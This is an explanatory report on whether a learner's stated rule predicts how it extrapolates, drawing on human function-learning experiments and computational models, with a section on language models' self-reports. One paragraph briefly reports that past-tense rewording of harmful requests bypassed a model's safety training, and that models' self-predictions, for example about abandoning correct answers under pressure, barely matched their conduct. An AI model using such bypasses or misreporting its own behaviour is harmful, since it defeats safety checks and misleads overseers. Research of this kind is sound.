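# Whether a Model's Stated Rule Predicts How It Generalizes

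## Three things that can differ: the target rule, the stated rule and the behaviour

A person or machine that learns from examples sees some inputs with their correct answers and must then answer new inputs. In an experiment, the researcher usually generates the correct answers with a hidden formula or condition, called the target rule. After training, the researcher can find out what the learner has picked up in two ways. Giving it new inputs shows its behaviour, and asking what rule it has learned produces its stated rule, which may be in words, a formula or computer code. People mostly act as though the stated rule predicts the behaviour. For example, an employer assumes that an apprentice who can explain when a filter needs changing will change it at the right time. Psychologists have tested this assumption in people, and AI researchers have begun to test it in language models.

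Much of the work on people studies function learning, in which a person learns from examples how one continuous quantity depends on another, such as how a plant's height depends on the dose of a growth hormone. The training range is the span of inputs for which the learner received examples or feedback. Responding to a new input inside that range is interpolation, and responding to one outside it is extrapolation. In both cases, the learner may apply a rule abstracted from the examples or compare the new input with exemplars, which are stored training examples.

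A language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots, can take the learner's place. It is a large network of simple connected units, and its developers train it on an enormous body of text by adjusting the strengths of the connections, or weights. Finetuning changes the weights again through further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, and the model picks up the pattern from examples in the prompt, the text to which it responds. How it does this is still largely unknown, though Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that examples in a prompt can affect part of the network exactly as a small change of weights would. When someone asks the model about its rule after in-context learning, the examples are still in the prompt, whereas after finetuning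 they usually are not and the model has to answer from what training left in its weights.

### Why examples from a limited range never settle the rule

Suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers from 30 to 70, and the target rule is

y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12.

The curve is an upside-down U, with a peak of 210 at x = 50 and a value of about 177 at either edge of the training range. The function comes from *Extrapolation* (DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel, 1997), an experiment on students. Three learners study the same forty-one examples. The quadratic learner works out the formula and uses it everywhere. The straight-line learner joins neighbouring examples with straight lines inside the training range. Past the edge, it continues in a straight line at the curve's slope there, falling 3⅓ for every step of 1. The nearest-answer learner stores the examples and, for any new input, repeats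 the answer of the closest one.

| Input | Quadratic learner | Straight-line learner | Nearest-answer learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 60 | 202 | 202 | 202 |
| 70 (edge of training) | 177 | 177 | 177 |
| 80 | 135 | 143 | 177 |
| 90 | 77 | 110 | 177 |
| 100 | 2 | 77 | 177 |

At x = 90 the formula gives 210 − 40²/12, or about 77. The straight line, which falls from 177 at x = 70, gives 110. The nearest-answer learner still uses the example at 70 and answers 177. On the training inputs the three give identical answers, and on inputs in between, such as 69.4, they differ by less than 2. A human learner's ordinary errors would easily hide a gap of that size. More examples from the same range would not help tell the three apart, because they would only bring the nearest-answer learner closer to the other two. DeLosh and colleagues make the same observation about their participants,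 whose differences would not have shown if the test had stopped at the edge of the training range.

Three continuations are only a sample. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* puts the general point, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points, and each added point removes infinitely many of them while leaving infinitely many in play. For the present example the proof takes a line. Add to the target rule the term

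c × (x − 30)(x − 31)(x − 32) … (x − 70).

At every training input one of the brackets is zero, so the term vanishes and the new curve fits all forty-one examples perfectly, whatever the constant c. At x = 90 none of the brackets is zero, so we can choose c to give the curve any value there. If we choose c to move the answer at 90 by 100 units, the curve changes by less than a trillionth of a unit anywhere inside the training range, so no amount of interpolation testing would detect the change.

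The same holds for rules that have nothing to do with curves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Saul Kripke's example of a person who has never added a number as large as 57. This person's past sums all fit addition, but they fit equally well an operation Kripke called quaddition, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 + 57, an adder should answer 125 and a "quadder" 5. Kripke used the case to ask a much larger question, whether there is any fact about which rule a person means. This report relies only on the narrower point that a finite record of answers does not determine the next one.

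Nobody expects the answer 5, and ordinary standards of good reasoning, such as simplicity, rule out both quaddition and the curve with forty-one brackets. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that arguments from underdetermination in science treat every logically possible response to the evidence as equally reasonable. That is a fair reply to the sceptic, but the examples alone still don't determine the answer outside the training range. The answer also depends on the learner's own leaning, for example towards short formulas, straight lines or nearby cases. Somebody could defend the leaning of each of the three learners in the table.

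People and language models sometimes generalize differently from the same examples without either making a mistake. In the number game, players see a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judge which others belong. *CogGym* (2026), a large comparison of human and machine judgements, includes a trial in which the given numbers were 15, 39 and 35. Only 18% of the people thought 41 likely to belong, but every run of every model accepted it, on the ground that all the given numbers were odd. The human answers look like a compromise between "odd numbers" and "numbers in the teens and thirties", while the models used the first compact rule that fitted. Only eleven people took part, and the researchers picked the trial because the disagreement was so stark, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur.

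Experimenters can reduce the number of rules that fit their examples by choosing the examples carefully. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built a text game in which a guardian's class and role determine the weapon that defeats it. If the only records show a large red weapon beating a ranger-prophet and a short purple one beating a captain-chirurgeon, "ranger" might determine the weapon's size, its colour or neither. Their examples therefore also include enough pairs of guardians that share one attribute and differ in the other to make the target rule recoverable, at least among the kinds of rule the designers had in mind. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) trained models to label strings of words by rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'", then tried to induce errors with misspellings, changes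 of case and other alterations. The researchers point out that even a perfect score would not rule out a rule like "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that appeared in none of the tests.

### Three comparisons

A researcher who has a target rule, a stated rule and a record of behaviour can make three comparisons. Comparing the stated rule with the target rule shows whether the stated rule is correct. Comparing the behaviour with the target rule shows whether the learner is competent. Only comparing the stated rule with the behaviour shows whether the stated rule predicts what the learner will do.

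In the worked example, a stated rule can match the target rule but not the learner's behaviour, or the reverse. Suppose the straight-line learner, when asked for the rule, writes down the quadratic formula. It may have recognised the shape from the examples without using the formula to answer. The stated rule is correct, but someone who relied on it would expect the learner to answer 77 at x = 90, when it actually answers 110. If the learner instead replied, "past 70 it just keeps dropping by about three and a third each time," it would be wrong about the target rule but would correctly predict its own answers.

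| Stated rule, and the answer it implies at 90 | Learner's actual answer at 90 | Report correct? | Learner competent? | Report predicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quadratic formula (77) | 77 | yes | yes | yes |
| The quadratic formula (77) | 110 | yes | no | no |
| A steady fall past 70 (110) | 110 | no | no | yes |
| A steady fall past 70 (110) | 77 | no | yes | no |
| A steady fall past 70 (110) | 177 | no | no | no |

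For a single input, these five patterns are the only ones possible, because if two of the three pairs match, the third must match too. If the stated rule and the behaviour both match the target rule, the stated rule predicts the behaviour correctly. If only one of them matches the target, the stated rule mispredicts the behaviour. If neither does, they may still match each other, and only a direct comparison will show whether they do.

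Separate average scores for stating the right rule and for following it don't determine how often a model's stated rule predicts its behaviour. Suppose a model states the right rule on 70 tasks out of 100 and also answers correctly on 70, with each task scored simply as right or wrong. Its stated rule could match its behaviour on anywhere from 40 to 100 tasks. If the model never gets both the rule and the answer wrong on the same task, the two match on only 40. If it always gets both wrong together, and the wrong rule always describes the wrong behaviour, they match on all 100. A study of whether stated rules predict behaviour therefore has to compare the two task by task.

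The report also has to predict behaviour outside the training range. Inside that range it will almost always succeed, because any stated rule that fits the examples will agree there with any behaviour that fits them. The quadratic formula predicts the nearest-answer learner's outputs to within 2 units for x from 30 to 70, but is off by 100 at x = 90. High agreement on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that the report would predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

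A stated rule can be true but too vague to predict a learner's answer. "It goes up and then comes down again" is true of the target rule, but it fits both the quadratic learner and the straight-line learner because it implies no particular number at 90. A reader who takes it to mean 77 has added something the rule does not specify. Kripke's sceptic goes further, arguing that any instruction an adder has learned by heart is itself open to deviant readings. Researchers need not go that far, but they do need either a stated rule definite enough to yield an answer for the input in question or an agreed way of getting from the words to an answer.

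Sherburn and colleagues use the third comparison to judge whether an explanation is faithful. They count it as faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour on a wide range of held-out inputs, including inputs of a different kind from the training examples. A model can therefore state a rule other than the intended one and still be marked as faithful, if that rule describes what it does. Because this standard covers only behaviour, an explanation could meet it and still misdescribe the process inside the model. For example, "contains 'lizard'" could meet the standard for a model that also checks for "zyrpluk", if no held-out input contained that word. Such an explanation may be good enough for predicting what the model will do next, at least until an input contains "zyrpluk".

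Such forecasts would be most useful to people who must decide whether an AI system is safe to release, because their tests cover only a small part of what the system will meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that testing before deployment cannot anticipate every way a system may fail, because it has so many possible uses. The report cites work in which putting a harmful request into the past tense bypassed a model's safety training. Tests of long tasks, in which a model uses tools or deals with several parties, are also expensive to build. Asking the model what it would do costs almost nothing, and in *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) observe that developers may be tempted to rely on the answer in the settings they cannot test. They ran nine evaluations of conduct, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. When models had only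 a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of +0.04 with what they did, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Those evaluations concerned general tendencies, though, and a model might do better when asked about one definite rule that it has just learned from examples.

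## How people extrapolate a learned function

The three learners in the worked example were invented, but some students in the experiment that supplied its function were much like them. DeLosh and colleagues ran that experiment because psychologists had trained people on many kinds of function but had hardly ever tested them outside the training range. The team knew of only three studies that had done so, one of them unpublished.

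### An experiment with 108 students

Undergraduates at Purdue University learned how the dose of an unknown substance affects a person's level of arousal. On each trial, a horizontal bar on a computer screen showed the dose, on a scale from 0 to 100. The student set the length of a second bar to predict the arousal, on a scale from 0 to 250, and then a third bar showed the correct answer. Training lasted 200 trials, all with doses between 30 and 70. A third of the students learned a straight line, y = 2.2x + 30, another third learned an exponential curve that climbs steeply and then levels off, and the rest learned the upside-down U of the worked example. After a one-minute break, the students completed 45 trials without feedback, which they had not been told to expect. These trials used doses that had not appeared in training, with 15 inside the training range, 15 below it and 15 above it.

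By the end of training, the average error was 2.4 units, about 1% of the scale. Students learning the straight line were more accurate at first than those learning the quadratic, but the gap had closed. The average error on new doses inside the training range was 3.2 units, so students interpolated nearly as accurately as they predicted the training examples.

DeLosh and colleagues also varied the number of different doses. Some students saw 8 doses 25 times each, some saw 20 doses 10 times each, and some saw 50 doses 4 times each. The number of doses made no reliable difference to learning or to the answers students gave afterwards, although one might expect students who saw only 8 pairs to memorize them and those who saw 50 to look for a rule.

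Outside the training range, the students gave answers far beyond any they had learned as correct, and on average these answers followed the general shape of the function. They were also less accurate than those inside it. Students who had learned the straight line answered too low on both sides of the range, while students who had learned either curve answered too high on both sides.

Extrapolating in a straight line would explain the second of these errors. Both curves bend downwards, so a straight line that continues from the edge of the training range passes above them. For the quadratic, the target rule gives about 10 at doses of 1 and 99, the most extreme doses tested, while the straight-line learner of the worked example would answer 80 at both. Students who extrapolated on both sides averaged 63 at the low extreme and 81 at the high one. The high-end average is close to the straight-line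 answer, but individual students differed. At least some followed the true curve closely all the way out, so others must have answered well above 80.

The errors of students who had learned the straight line are harder to explain. They could have answered correctly by extending the line or working out the formula, yet their answers were too low. Below the training range, the answers seem to be pulled towards the origin. The target rule gives an arousal of 30 at a dose of zero, so someone who assumes that no substance means no effect will answer too low there. That assumption doesn't explain why students also answered too low above 70. DeLosh and colleagues concluded that many of the students had not found or had not applied a simple linear rule, even though one was available and their interpolation was very accurate.

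Averages can also hide differences between people, so the researchers looked at each student separately. Everyone who had learned the line or the exponential extrapolated in the same direction as the group. Of the 36 who had learned the quadratic, 29 extrapolated on both sides, 5 on the low side only and 2 on neither. No case was borderline, since each student either stayed within the range of learned answers or left it by at least ten times the spread of their own interpolation errors. The five continued the arm of the curve that rises from left to right but not the arm that falls, which would fit an expectation that functions rise. The last two gave flat runs of answers taken from training, much as the nearest-answer learner would.

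All these students had instructions to learn the relation between dose and arousal, which might have prompted them to look for a rule. In a second experiment, DeLosh and colleagues told 24 students only to learn each pair, without mentioning that the pairs were related. They also changed the story to a growth hormone and the height of a plant, in case beliefs about drugs had shaped the first results. After 60 training trials on a quadratic, the students extrapolated almost exactly as the earlier group had, including the overestimates. People evidently extrapolate even when no one asks them to look for a pattern.

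### The pull towards straight and rising lines

*Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*, by Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues, reviews several decades of other learning experiments that point to the same leanings. People learn rising functions faster than falling ones, and straight rising lines faster than curved ones. They are slower still with functions that change direction, and slowest with cyclic functions, which rise and fall repeatedly. When people start on an S-shaped curve with a neutral cover story, their first answers correlate best with a straight line, and they move towards the curve only as they get more feedback.

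People are also biased towards straight lines inside the training range. In data that Busemeyer and colleagues took from Byun's work on five increasing functions, people answered too low where a curve bulged upwards and too high where it sagged. Someone who replaced a bend with a straight line between two points on it would make these errors. Outside the range, the same bias produces errors of the opposite sign, because a straight continuation passes above a curve that bulges upwards.

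Extending a straight line underestimates growth that accelerates. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people grossly underestimate such growth, whether it is shown as numbers or as a graph. The error was considerably smaller when the series decreased. So people do not necessarily extrapolate rising functions better, even though they learn them faster.

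The leaning is easier to see when one learner's answers become the next learner's training data. Psychologists at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette and elsewhere arranged 288 students in 32 chains of nine. The first student in each chain studied 50 pairs that followed a rising line, a falling line or a U-shaped curve, or were matched at random. That student then answered 50 test inputs without feedback, and the next student trained on those answers. If every learner combines the examples with the same prior leaning according to the rules of probability, and draws answers from the result, the chain will in the long run reproduce that leaning regardless of the original data. After nine students, 28 of the 32 chains had reached a rising straight line, including chains that began with random pairs. Three had reached a falling line, and one had not settled.

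These inputs covered the whole scale, and each student saw each pair only once. The chains therefore show what people add when they have little evidence, which may differ from what they do at the edge of a range they have learned well. But even after thorough training, old expectations can return. The names of the quantities are enough to create these expectations. If the input is the price of merchandise and the output is its quality, people expect quality to rise with price, and they do worse at first if trained on a falling relation. Busemeyer and colleagues report that they gradually adjust and learn the function.

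Byun tested such learners outside the training range in a 1995 dissertation, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*. They tended to fall back on their prior knowledge, even when they had learned the training function very well. Feedback seems to have changed their responses within the training range and left their older expectation in place elsewhere. If a learner who did this had described the trained function perfectly, the description would have been a poor forecast of their extrapolations.

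Neither tendency limits what people can do. Cyclic functions are the hardest to learn and the least like a straight line, but people extrapolated one with surprising accuracy in a 2004 experiment by Bott and Heit, described in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning* (Said and Fischer, 2021). Bott and Heit tested extrapolation several times during the experiment, while most researchers train people first and test them once at the end.

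Memory may account for part of the difficulty. In most of these experiments, people see one pair at a time and have to remember the rest. People who see all the points together in a scatter plot can find and continue complicated curves. A study that directly compared the two arrangements attributed the difference to how much of the data people had available. But having the numbers in view is not always enough. When Said and Fischer showed all the values of a curving series on one screen, people extrapolated it no more accurately than when the values appeared one after another.

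### Rule learners and exemplar learners

The two flat extrapolators out of 36 could have been bored or confused. McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2014), in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, proposed instead that people differ in what they try to do during training. Some, called exemplar learners, concentrate on the particular examples and their answers. Others, called rule learners, look for the regularity behind the examples.

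One experiment tested whether people learn a function's shape or rely on stored examples. Participants trained only on inputs around the bottom of a V-shaped function, so all the correct answers in training were low. People who have found the V should give higher and higher answers as the inputs move away from the middle, while people who rely on stored examples should keep giving low ones.

Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, used the same task with a story about a Martian organism that absorbs one substance and releases another. The bottom of the V was at an input of 100. People had 200 training trials with the odd numbers from 81 to 119, then responded to inputs from 50 to 75 and from 125 to 150 without feedback. A third possible continuation, a zigzag that changes direction every 20 units and includes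 the V, also fits the training examples perfectly. Herzog and Goldwater's formulas give the three continuations below.

| Input | V continues | Zigzag | Nearest stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 (edge of training) | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 130 | 76 | 32 | 51 |
| 140 | 98 | 10 | 51 |
| 150 | 120 | 32 | 51 |

Of the 96 participants, 71 provided usable data and reached the required accuracy by the last block of training. Sixteen of them continued the V and twelve continued the zigzag. The remaining 43 matched neither rule closely enough, and Herzog and Goldwater counted them as exemplar learners. As a group, these 43 gave fairly flat answers, but the category includes everyone who failed the other two tests, so it may include people who followed a rule that nobody tested for. For example, the zigzag learners' answers stayed within the trained range, and a researcher who tested only for the V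 would have counted them as exemplar learners too.

All 71 learners had passed the same accuracy test, so a training score is little help in identifying which kind of learner someone is. The more common kind also differed between experiments. Among the Purdue students who learned the quadratic, 29 of 36 extrapolated on both sides, whereas most of this online sample were exemplar learners. The two experiments differed in the function, the participants and the method of classification, so it is hard to say what caused the reversal.

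If people kept to one approach from task to task, a test in one setting might help predict how they would generalize in another. McDaniel and colleagues found some evidence that people do keep to one approach. *Individual Differences in Function Learning* (Fadler, 2012) described their studies before they were published. In one study, people who had already done the V task learned to sort imaginary animals into two categories. Some of the test animals differed from a training animal by a single feature, and for half of these the difference put the animal in the other category. Exemplar learners who had mastered the training animals tended to misclassify that half, putting them in the same category as the animals they resembled. Rule learners did about equally well whether or not the changed feature switched the category.

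Intelligence doesn't seem to explain the difference. According to Fadler, rule learners and exemplar learners had similar overall scores on Raven's matrices, a test of non-verbal reasoning. Rule learners with higher scores mastered the training examples sooner, but exemplar learners with higher scores did not. This suggests that the two groups learned differently during training, although we can't use it to tell which group a person belongs to from their training record.

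Herzog and Goldwater tested stability more broadly with five tasks that separate the two approaches. A person's classification on the V task correlated at 0.40 with performance on sorting shapes, and at about 0.3 with performance on both sorting made-up words and matching objects in pairs of pictures. The correlation with the fifth task, about combinations of foods and allergic reactions, was weaker and not statistically reliable. Correlations of this size indicate a real tendency, but the same person could still look for a rule in one task and memorize in another. Herzog and Goldwater also cite evidence that people change approach in the middle of a task when their first one is not working.

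The evidence outside the laboratory is similar in strength. Fadler had people read passages and answer questions about them. Rule learners did better on every type of question in the first experiment, but a second experiment did not reproduce the result. Herzog and Goldwater summarize two studies of university courses, one in biology and one in chemistry. Both kinds of learner did equally well on exam questions about material they had already seen, but rule learners did better on questions that required applying it to something new.

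Researchers disagree about where the tendency comes from. McDaniel and colleagues found that people with greater working memory, the capacity to hold several things in mind and work on them at once, were more likely to be rule learners. They suggested that finding a rule requires comparing several examples while keeping them all in mind. Herzog and Goldwater found no such link. In their study, the V task had a correlation of only 0.05 with operation span, the measure McDaniel and colleagues had used, which requires people to remember letters while checking sums. But a modest relation would be easy to miss with about seventy people, and Herzog and Goldwater are more confident that approach and capacity are distinct than that they are wholly unrelated. If they are right, some exemplar learners could find the rule but do not approach the task that way.

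Other people may find the rule and then not use it. Said and Fischer showed 511 people how a population of bacteria declined, slowly at first and then faster. The participants made predictions for eight time points with feedback and for five later ones without. By the usual scoring, fewer than a fifth of them extrapolated by the rule, and the rest continued in a straight line or stayed flat. They also chose the graph that best described the decline from a set of six, made up of three shapes with two slopes each. For the first population, 67% of those whom the usual scoring would call exemplar learners chose the right shape, and 37% chose both the right shape and the right slope. Guessing would give 33% and 17%. The graphs included the points from training, so some people may have chosen correctly by remembering those values.

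In a second experiment, Said and Fischer tried to remove that advantage by having people draw their continuation on a grid. About half drew a line that curved downwards as the target rule does, compared with fewer than a fifth who extrapolated by the rule when they typed in numbers. But much of that gain depends on the scoring. When the researchers required the line to get steeper at every step, the share fell to 20% for one population and 29% for the other. The graph choices are better evidence that people who extrapolate flat or in a straight line may still have noticed the curve.

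## Rule, exemplar and hybrid models of extrapolation

A person who continues a learned curve in a straight line may have the wrong formula in mind, or no formula at all. These possibilities are hard to tell apart from the answers alone, so psychologists have built computer models of function learning and compared them with people. Each model specifies what a learner keeps from the examples and how the learner uses it to answer for a new input, and therefore implies what the learner could truthfully say about its rule.

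DeLosh and colleagues compared four models with the answers of their 108 students. They adjusted each model until it came within 1.2 units, on average, of the students' answers over the last 50 training trials, then ran it on the test inputs without further adjustment. All four models could match the training data this closely, so only extrapolation could distinguish them.

### Learning a formula

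The oldest of these models goes back to J. D. Carroll, who proposed in 1963 that people assume a family of functions and use the examples to work out which member they are seeing. The usual family is the polynomials, which are sums of powers of the input, each with its own coefficient:

y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x² + … + bₚxᵖ.

The learner keeps only the coefficients. In the worked example, the target rule multiplies out to b₀ = 1⅔, b₁ = 8⅓ and b₂ = −1/12. The learner uses the same formula inside and outside the training range, so at x = 90 it computes 1⅔ + 750 − 675, or about 77, just as it would compute an answer at 60.

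Brehmer added in 1974 that people try a straight line first, then a quadratic and then a cubic. Busemeyer and colleagues objected that Brehmer never specified when learners give up a hypothesis or how they choose coefficients to try. DeLosh and colleagues addressed this with a standard engineering method that adjusts the coefficients after every trial in proportion to the error. They used the lowest-degree polynomial that matched the training data, which was degree 1 for the straight line, 2 for the quadratic and 3 for the exponential.

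The polynomial model fails to match the students' answers because it extrapolates too accurately. It reproduces the straight line and the quadratic exactly on both sides of the training range, whereas the students answered too low on the line and too high on the quadratic. No power from 1 to 10 produced the students' pattern of errors. A variant by Koh and Meyer, which fits polynomials to the logarithms of the quantities, does make errors outside the range, but some are in the opposite direction from the students' errors. Its answers are too high above the range on the straight line and too low below the range on the quadratic.

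The students' average may not rule out the polynomial model, because it could combine different kinds of learner. If two thirds of a group answered 77 at x = 90 and one third repeated the trained answer of 177, the group would average about 110 even though no one had followed a straight line. But even the students who extrapolated on both sides averaged far too high, so the model may be right only about those who followed the true curve closely.

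A polynomial learner has a rule to report, and anyone who can do the arithmetic could use it to predict the learner's answer at 90. Under Brehmer's theory, the accuracy of that prediction also depends on when the learner reports the rule. Anderson and Seow, in *Discontinuities in function learning*, contrast the theory's two stages with the gradual learning that most later models assume. In the first stage the learner finds a suitable kind of rule, and in the second works out the details. A learner still testing a straight line could truthfully report that rule and have dropped it ten trials later.

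### Storing examples and answering by similarity

The associative-learning model, ALM, contains no formula for the function. Busemeyer and colleagues adapted it from a successful model of how people learn categories. It has a row of input nodes, one for each possible dose, and a row of output nodes, one for each possible level of arousal. When a dose x appears, the input node for dose xᵢ becomes active according to how close xᵢ is to x:

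aᵢ = exp(−γ(x − xᵢ)²).

The number γ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. DeLosh and colleagues needed γ = 3 to match the students who learned the quadratic. At that setting, a node half a unit from the dose has an activation of 0.47, and a node two units away has almost none.

The input nodes pass their activation to the output nodes through weighted connections, so that output node j receives

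oⱼ = wⱼ₁a₁ + wⱼ₂a₂ + … + wⱼₙaₙ.

The model's average answer is the mean of all the output values, each counted in proportion to its node's share of the total activation. After feedback, each connection changes by

α(fⱼ − oⱼ)aᵢ,

where α is the learning rate and fⱼ is high for output nodes near the correct answer. The factor aᵢ confines the change to inputs close to the one that has just appeared.

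This works well inside the training range, where every new dose has trained neighbours on both sides. At x = 90 the closest trained dose is 70, so ALM produces about 177. DeLosh and colleagues tried to fix the model by making similarity much broader, which worsened its fit to the training data. It then produced some answers beyond the trained ones, but they did not go far enough at any γ between 0.003 and 3. Only the two students who gave flat runs of trained answers behaved like ALM on both sides of the training range.

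ALM does help explain Byun's finding that people may return to old expectations outside the training range. Busemeyer and colleagues represent prior knowledge as the network's initial connection weights. Training changes the weights near the trained inputs and leaves distant ones almost unchanged. Suppose the initial weights produce predictions of arousal that rise in proportion to dose, from 0 at the bottom of the scale to 250 at the top. After thorough training on the quadratic between 30 and 70, the network's output at x = 90 would still be about 225.

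A learner of this kind has no rule relating dose to arousal. It could truthfully describe its procedure by saying, "I remember that 70 went with about 177, and for anything new I go by the closest thing I remember." That description would correctly predict its answer at 90. If an experimenter asks for the rule instead, the learner may look over its stored examples and describe an upside-down U, but its own answers don't follow that shape past 70.

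### Drawing the line only when the test comes

DeLosh and colleagues' own proposal was a hybrid, the extrapolation-association model, or EXAM. It trains in essentially the same way as ALM, with one input node for each training dose. It differs in how it answers. EXAM first matches the new input x to a similar training input Xᵢ, usually the nearest. It then retrieves the learned answer Y(Xᵢ) and the answers for the training inputs on either side, and uses those two neighbours to work out a slope:

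y = Y(Xᵢ) + (x − Xᵢ) × [Y(Xᵢ₊₁) − Y(Xᵢ₋₁)] / [Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₁].

The first term is the remembered answer, much as in ALM, and the second adds a linear change to it. The largest training input has no neighbour above it, so EXAM computes the slope from that input and the one just below it.

For students who saw 20 different doses, the two highest were 68.5 and 70. With exact recall, the answers at those doses are 181.5 and 176.7, a fall of about 3.21 per unit. EXAM's answer at x = 90 is therefore 176.7 − 20 × 3.21, or 112.5. For students who saw 8 doses, the two highest were 64 and 69.5, which gives a shallower slope and an answer of 121. For those who saw 50 doses, the answer is 111. These differences are small, which fits DeLosh and colleagues' finding that the number of doses did not reliably affect students' extrapolations.

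| | Straight line | Exponential | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | too low on both sides | too high on both sides | too high on both sides |
| Polynomial | correct | correct below the range, too high above it | correct |
| ALM | close to the trained answers | close to the trained answers | close to the trained answers |
| EXAM | too low at some settings, with a poorer match below the range | too high on both sides | too high on both sides |

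EXAM came closest overall, and McDaniel and Busemeyer reached the same conclusion in a later comparison, *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation*, after giving the rule models more psychologically plausible ways of learning. EXAM's account of the straight line is less convincing, because the model answers too low there only if it has learned the outermost examples less well than the others. Its answers start at zero and climb towards the correct values, but those for the outermost inputs climb less because these inputs have trained neighbours on only one side. This makes the slope too shallow at the upper end and too steep at the lower end, so the answers are too low on both sides. When DeLosh and colleagues used the same settings for all three functions, EXAM continued the line correctly, unlike the students.

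EXAM also matches the quadratic imperfectly. It treats the two sides of the curve alike, and with exact recall it gives between 81 and 96 at both extremes of the scale, whereas the students' answers were lower at the low end than at the high end. EXAM's straight-line extrapolation also cannot reproduce the cyclic functions that Bott and Heit's participants continued.

A learner that works as EXAM describes may state a rule that doesn't match how it extrapolates. DeLosh and colleagues note that in their model, abstraction does not happen until the learner has to extrapolate. At the end of training, the learner has associations between doses and answers but has not yet computed the slope that will produce its answer at 90. If an experimenter asks for the rule then, the learner has to construct one. It might fit a curve to the remembered examples and report an upside-down U, then extrapolate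 in a straight line a minute later. The report would be sincere, but it would come from a different operation on the same memories than the extrapolation did.

The wording of the question might therefore matter. "How does arousal depend on dose?" prompts the learner to summarize what it has seen, whereas "What would you answer at 90?" could lead it to carry out the same step it will use in the test, in which case its forecast should be right. A learner that worked like EXAM could thus describe its rule poorly and still predict its next answer accurately.

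DeLosh and colleagues also considered a version in which the learner stores local slopes during training. That learner would have something to report before the test, such as "near 70 it drops about three for each step." The two versions make essentially identical predictions, and the researchers could not use their data to distinguish them. So even a complete record of someone's answers might not show whether the person had a rule when they stated one.

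To explain differences between students, DeLosh and colleagues suggested that people take the straight-line step on only some trials. At x = 90, someone who took it half the time would answer about 113 on some trials and 177 on others. Their average would be about 145, which is close to neither answer, and reporting a single formula would misrepresent how they responded.

### Different rules for different regions

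People can also hold rules that contradict each other. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which people learned how wind and slope affect the speed of a fire. They learned one relation for ordinary forest fires and another for "back burns", which firefighters light to limit later damage. Changing only the label on a problem could change a person's answer. Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke, in *Population of Linear Experts* (2004), call this knowledge partitioning, in which knowledge is divided into independent parcels that may contradict one another.

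This can also happen without labels. In one experiment, Kalish and colleagues trained people on two separate line segments with the same slope but different heights, leaving a gap between them. When tested in the gap, many people gave some answers that fit one line and some that fit the other. A learner using a single formula would have given answers clustered around one value.

The model that Kalish and the others proposed, POLE, starts with a large stock of fixed straight lines, the "experts" of its name. A gating network learns which lines have been accurate for which inputs and uses this record to choose a line for each new input. Harris and Minda (2005), in *Function Learning with an Ensemble of Linear Experts and Off-The-Shelf Category-Learning Models*, give equations for a close relative. Line k offers the answer

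Oₖ = wₖx − bₖ,

and the model chooses it with probability

exp(φGₖ) / [exp(φG₁) + exp(φG₂) + …],

where Gₖ is the gate's support for line k at this input and φ sets how consistently the model picks the best-supported line. Harris and Minda let the lines adjust their slopes during training, whereas POLE only learns which of its lines to use.

In the worked example, the gate would probably select a line for x = 90 that had been accurate near 70. A line matching the curve's slope at 70 would give 110, and a shallower line through the trained answers at 60 and 70 would give 127. When two lines have similar support, the gate selects between them by chance, so the model might give 110 on one trial and 127 on the next.

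POLE accounts for the divided answers that EXAM cannot produce, but it is less successful as a general model of extrapolation. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2009 comparison in which POLE generally fitted people's training answers better than EXAM did, but EXAM better predicted their answers to new inputs. Harris tried to rebuild POLE with help from Kalish and part of the original program, but could not reproduce the published behaviour without radically changing the published settings. Harris and Minda objected to this particular model but kept the idea of choosing among simple lines.

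A partitioned learner's report can be true but misleading because it covers only one parcel. Someone who learned about fires might accurately explain how wind affects a forest fire, then apply the other relation to a back burn. The report would need to state when it applies, for example "this is what I do when the fire is labeled a forest fire." In the gap between two lines, even that would not be enough, because the most accurate report would be that the answer is sometimes one value and sometimes another.

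### Rules and similarity as one computation

The models described so far either keep formulas and remembered examples separate or use them in sequence. In *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes*, Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues proposed that using a formula and using remembered examples can be two descriptions of the same computation. Lucas and colleagues developed the idea further.

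The worked example shows how this can be. Suppose a learner has only the examples at 30, 50 and 70, with answers 176⅔, 210 and 176⅔. Exactly one quadratic passes through them, and at x = 90 it gives 76⅔. The learner can get the same number without ever finding the formula, by combining the stored answers:

1 × 176⅔ − 3 × 210 + 3 × 176⅔ = 76⅔.

The weights 1, −3 and 3 depend only on the inputs, so for any three answers at 30, 50 and 70, the weighted sum is the value at 90 of the quadratic through them. The nearest-answer learner also uses a weighted sum of the stored answers, but its weights are 0, 0 and 1.

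A Gaussian process is a general way of finding such weights. The modeller chooses a kernel, a function K(x, x′) that specifies how strongly the learner expects the answers at two inputs to vary together. If k lists the kernel values between the new input and each trained input, K is the table of kernel values among the trained inputs, and y lists the trained answers, then the prediction is

kᵀK⁻¹y,

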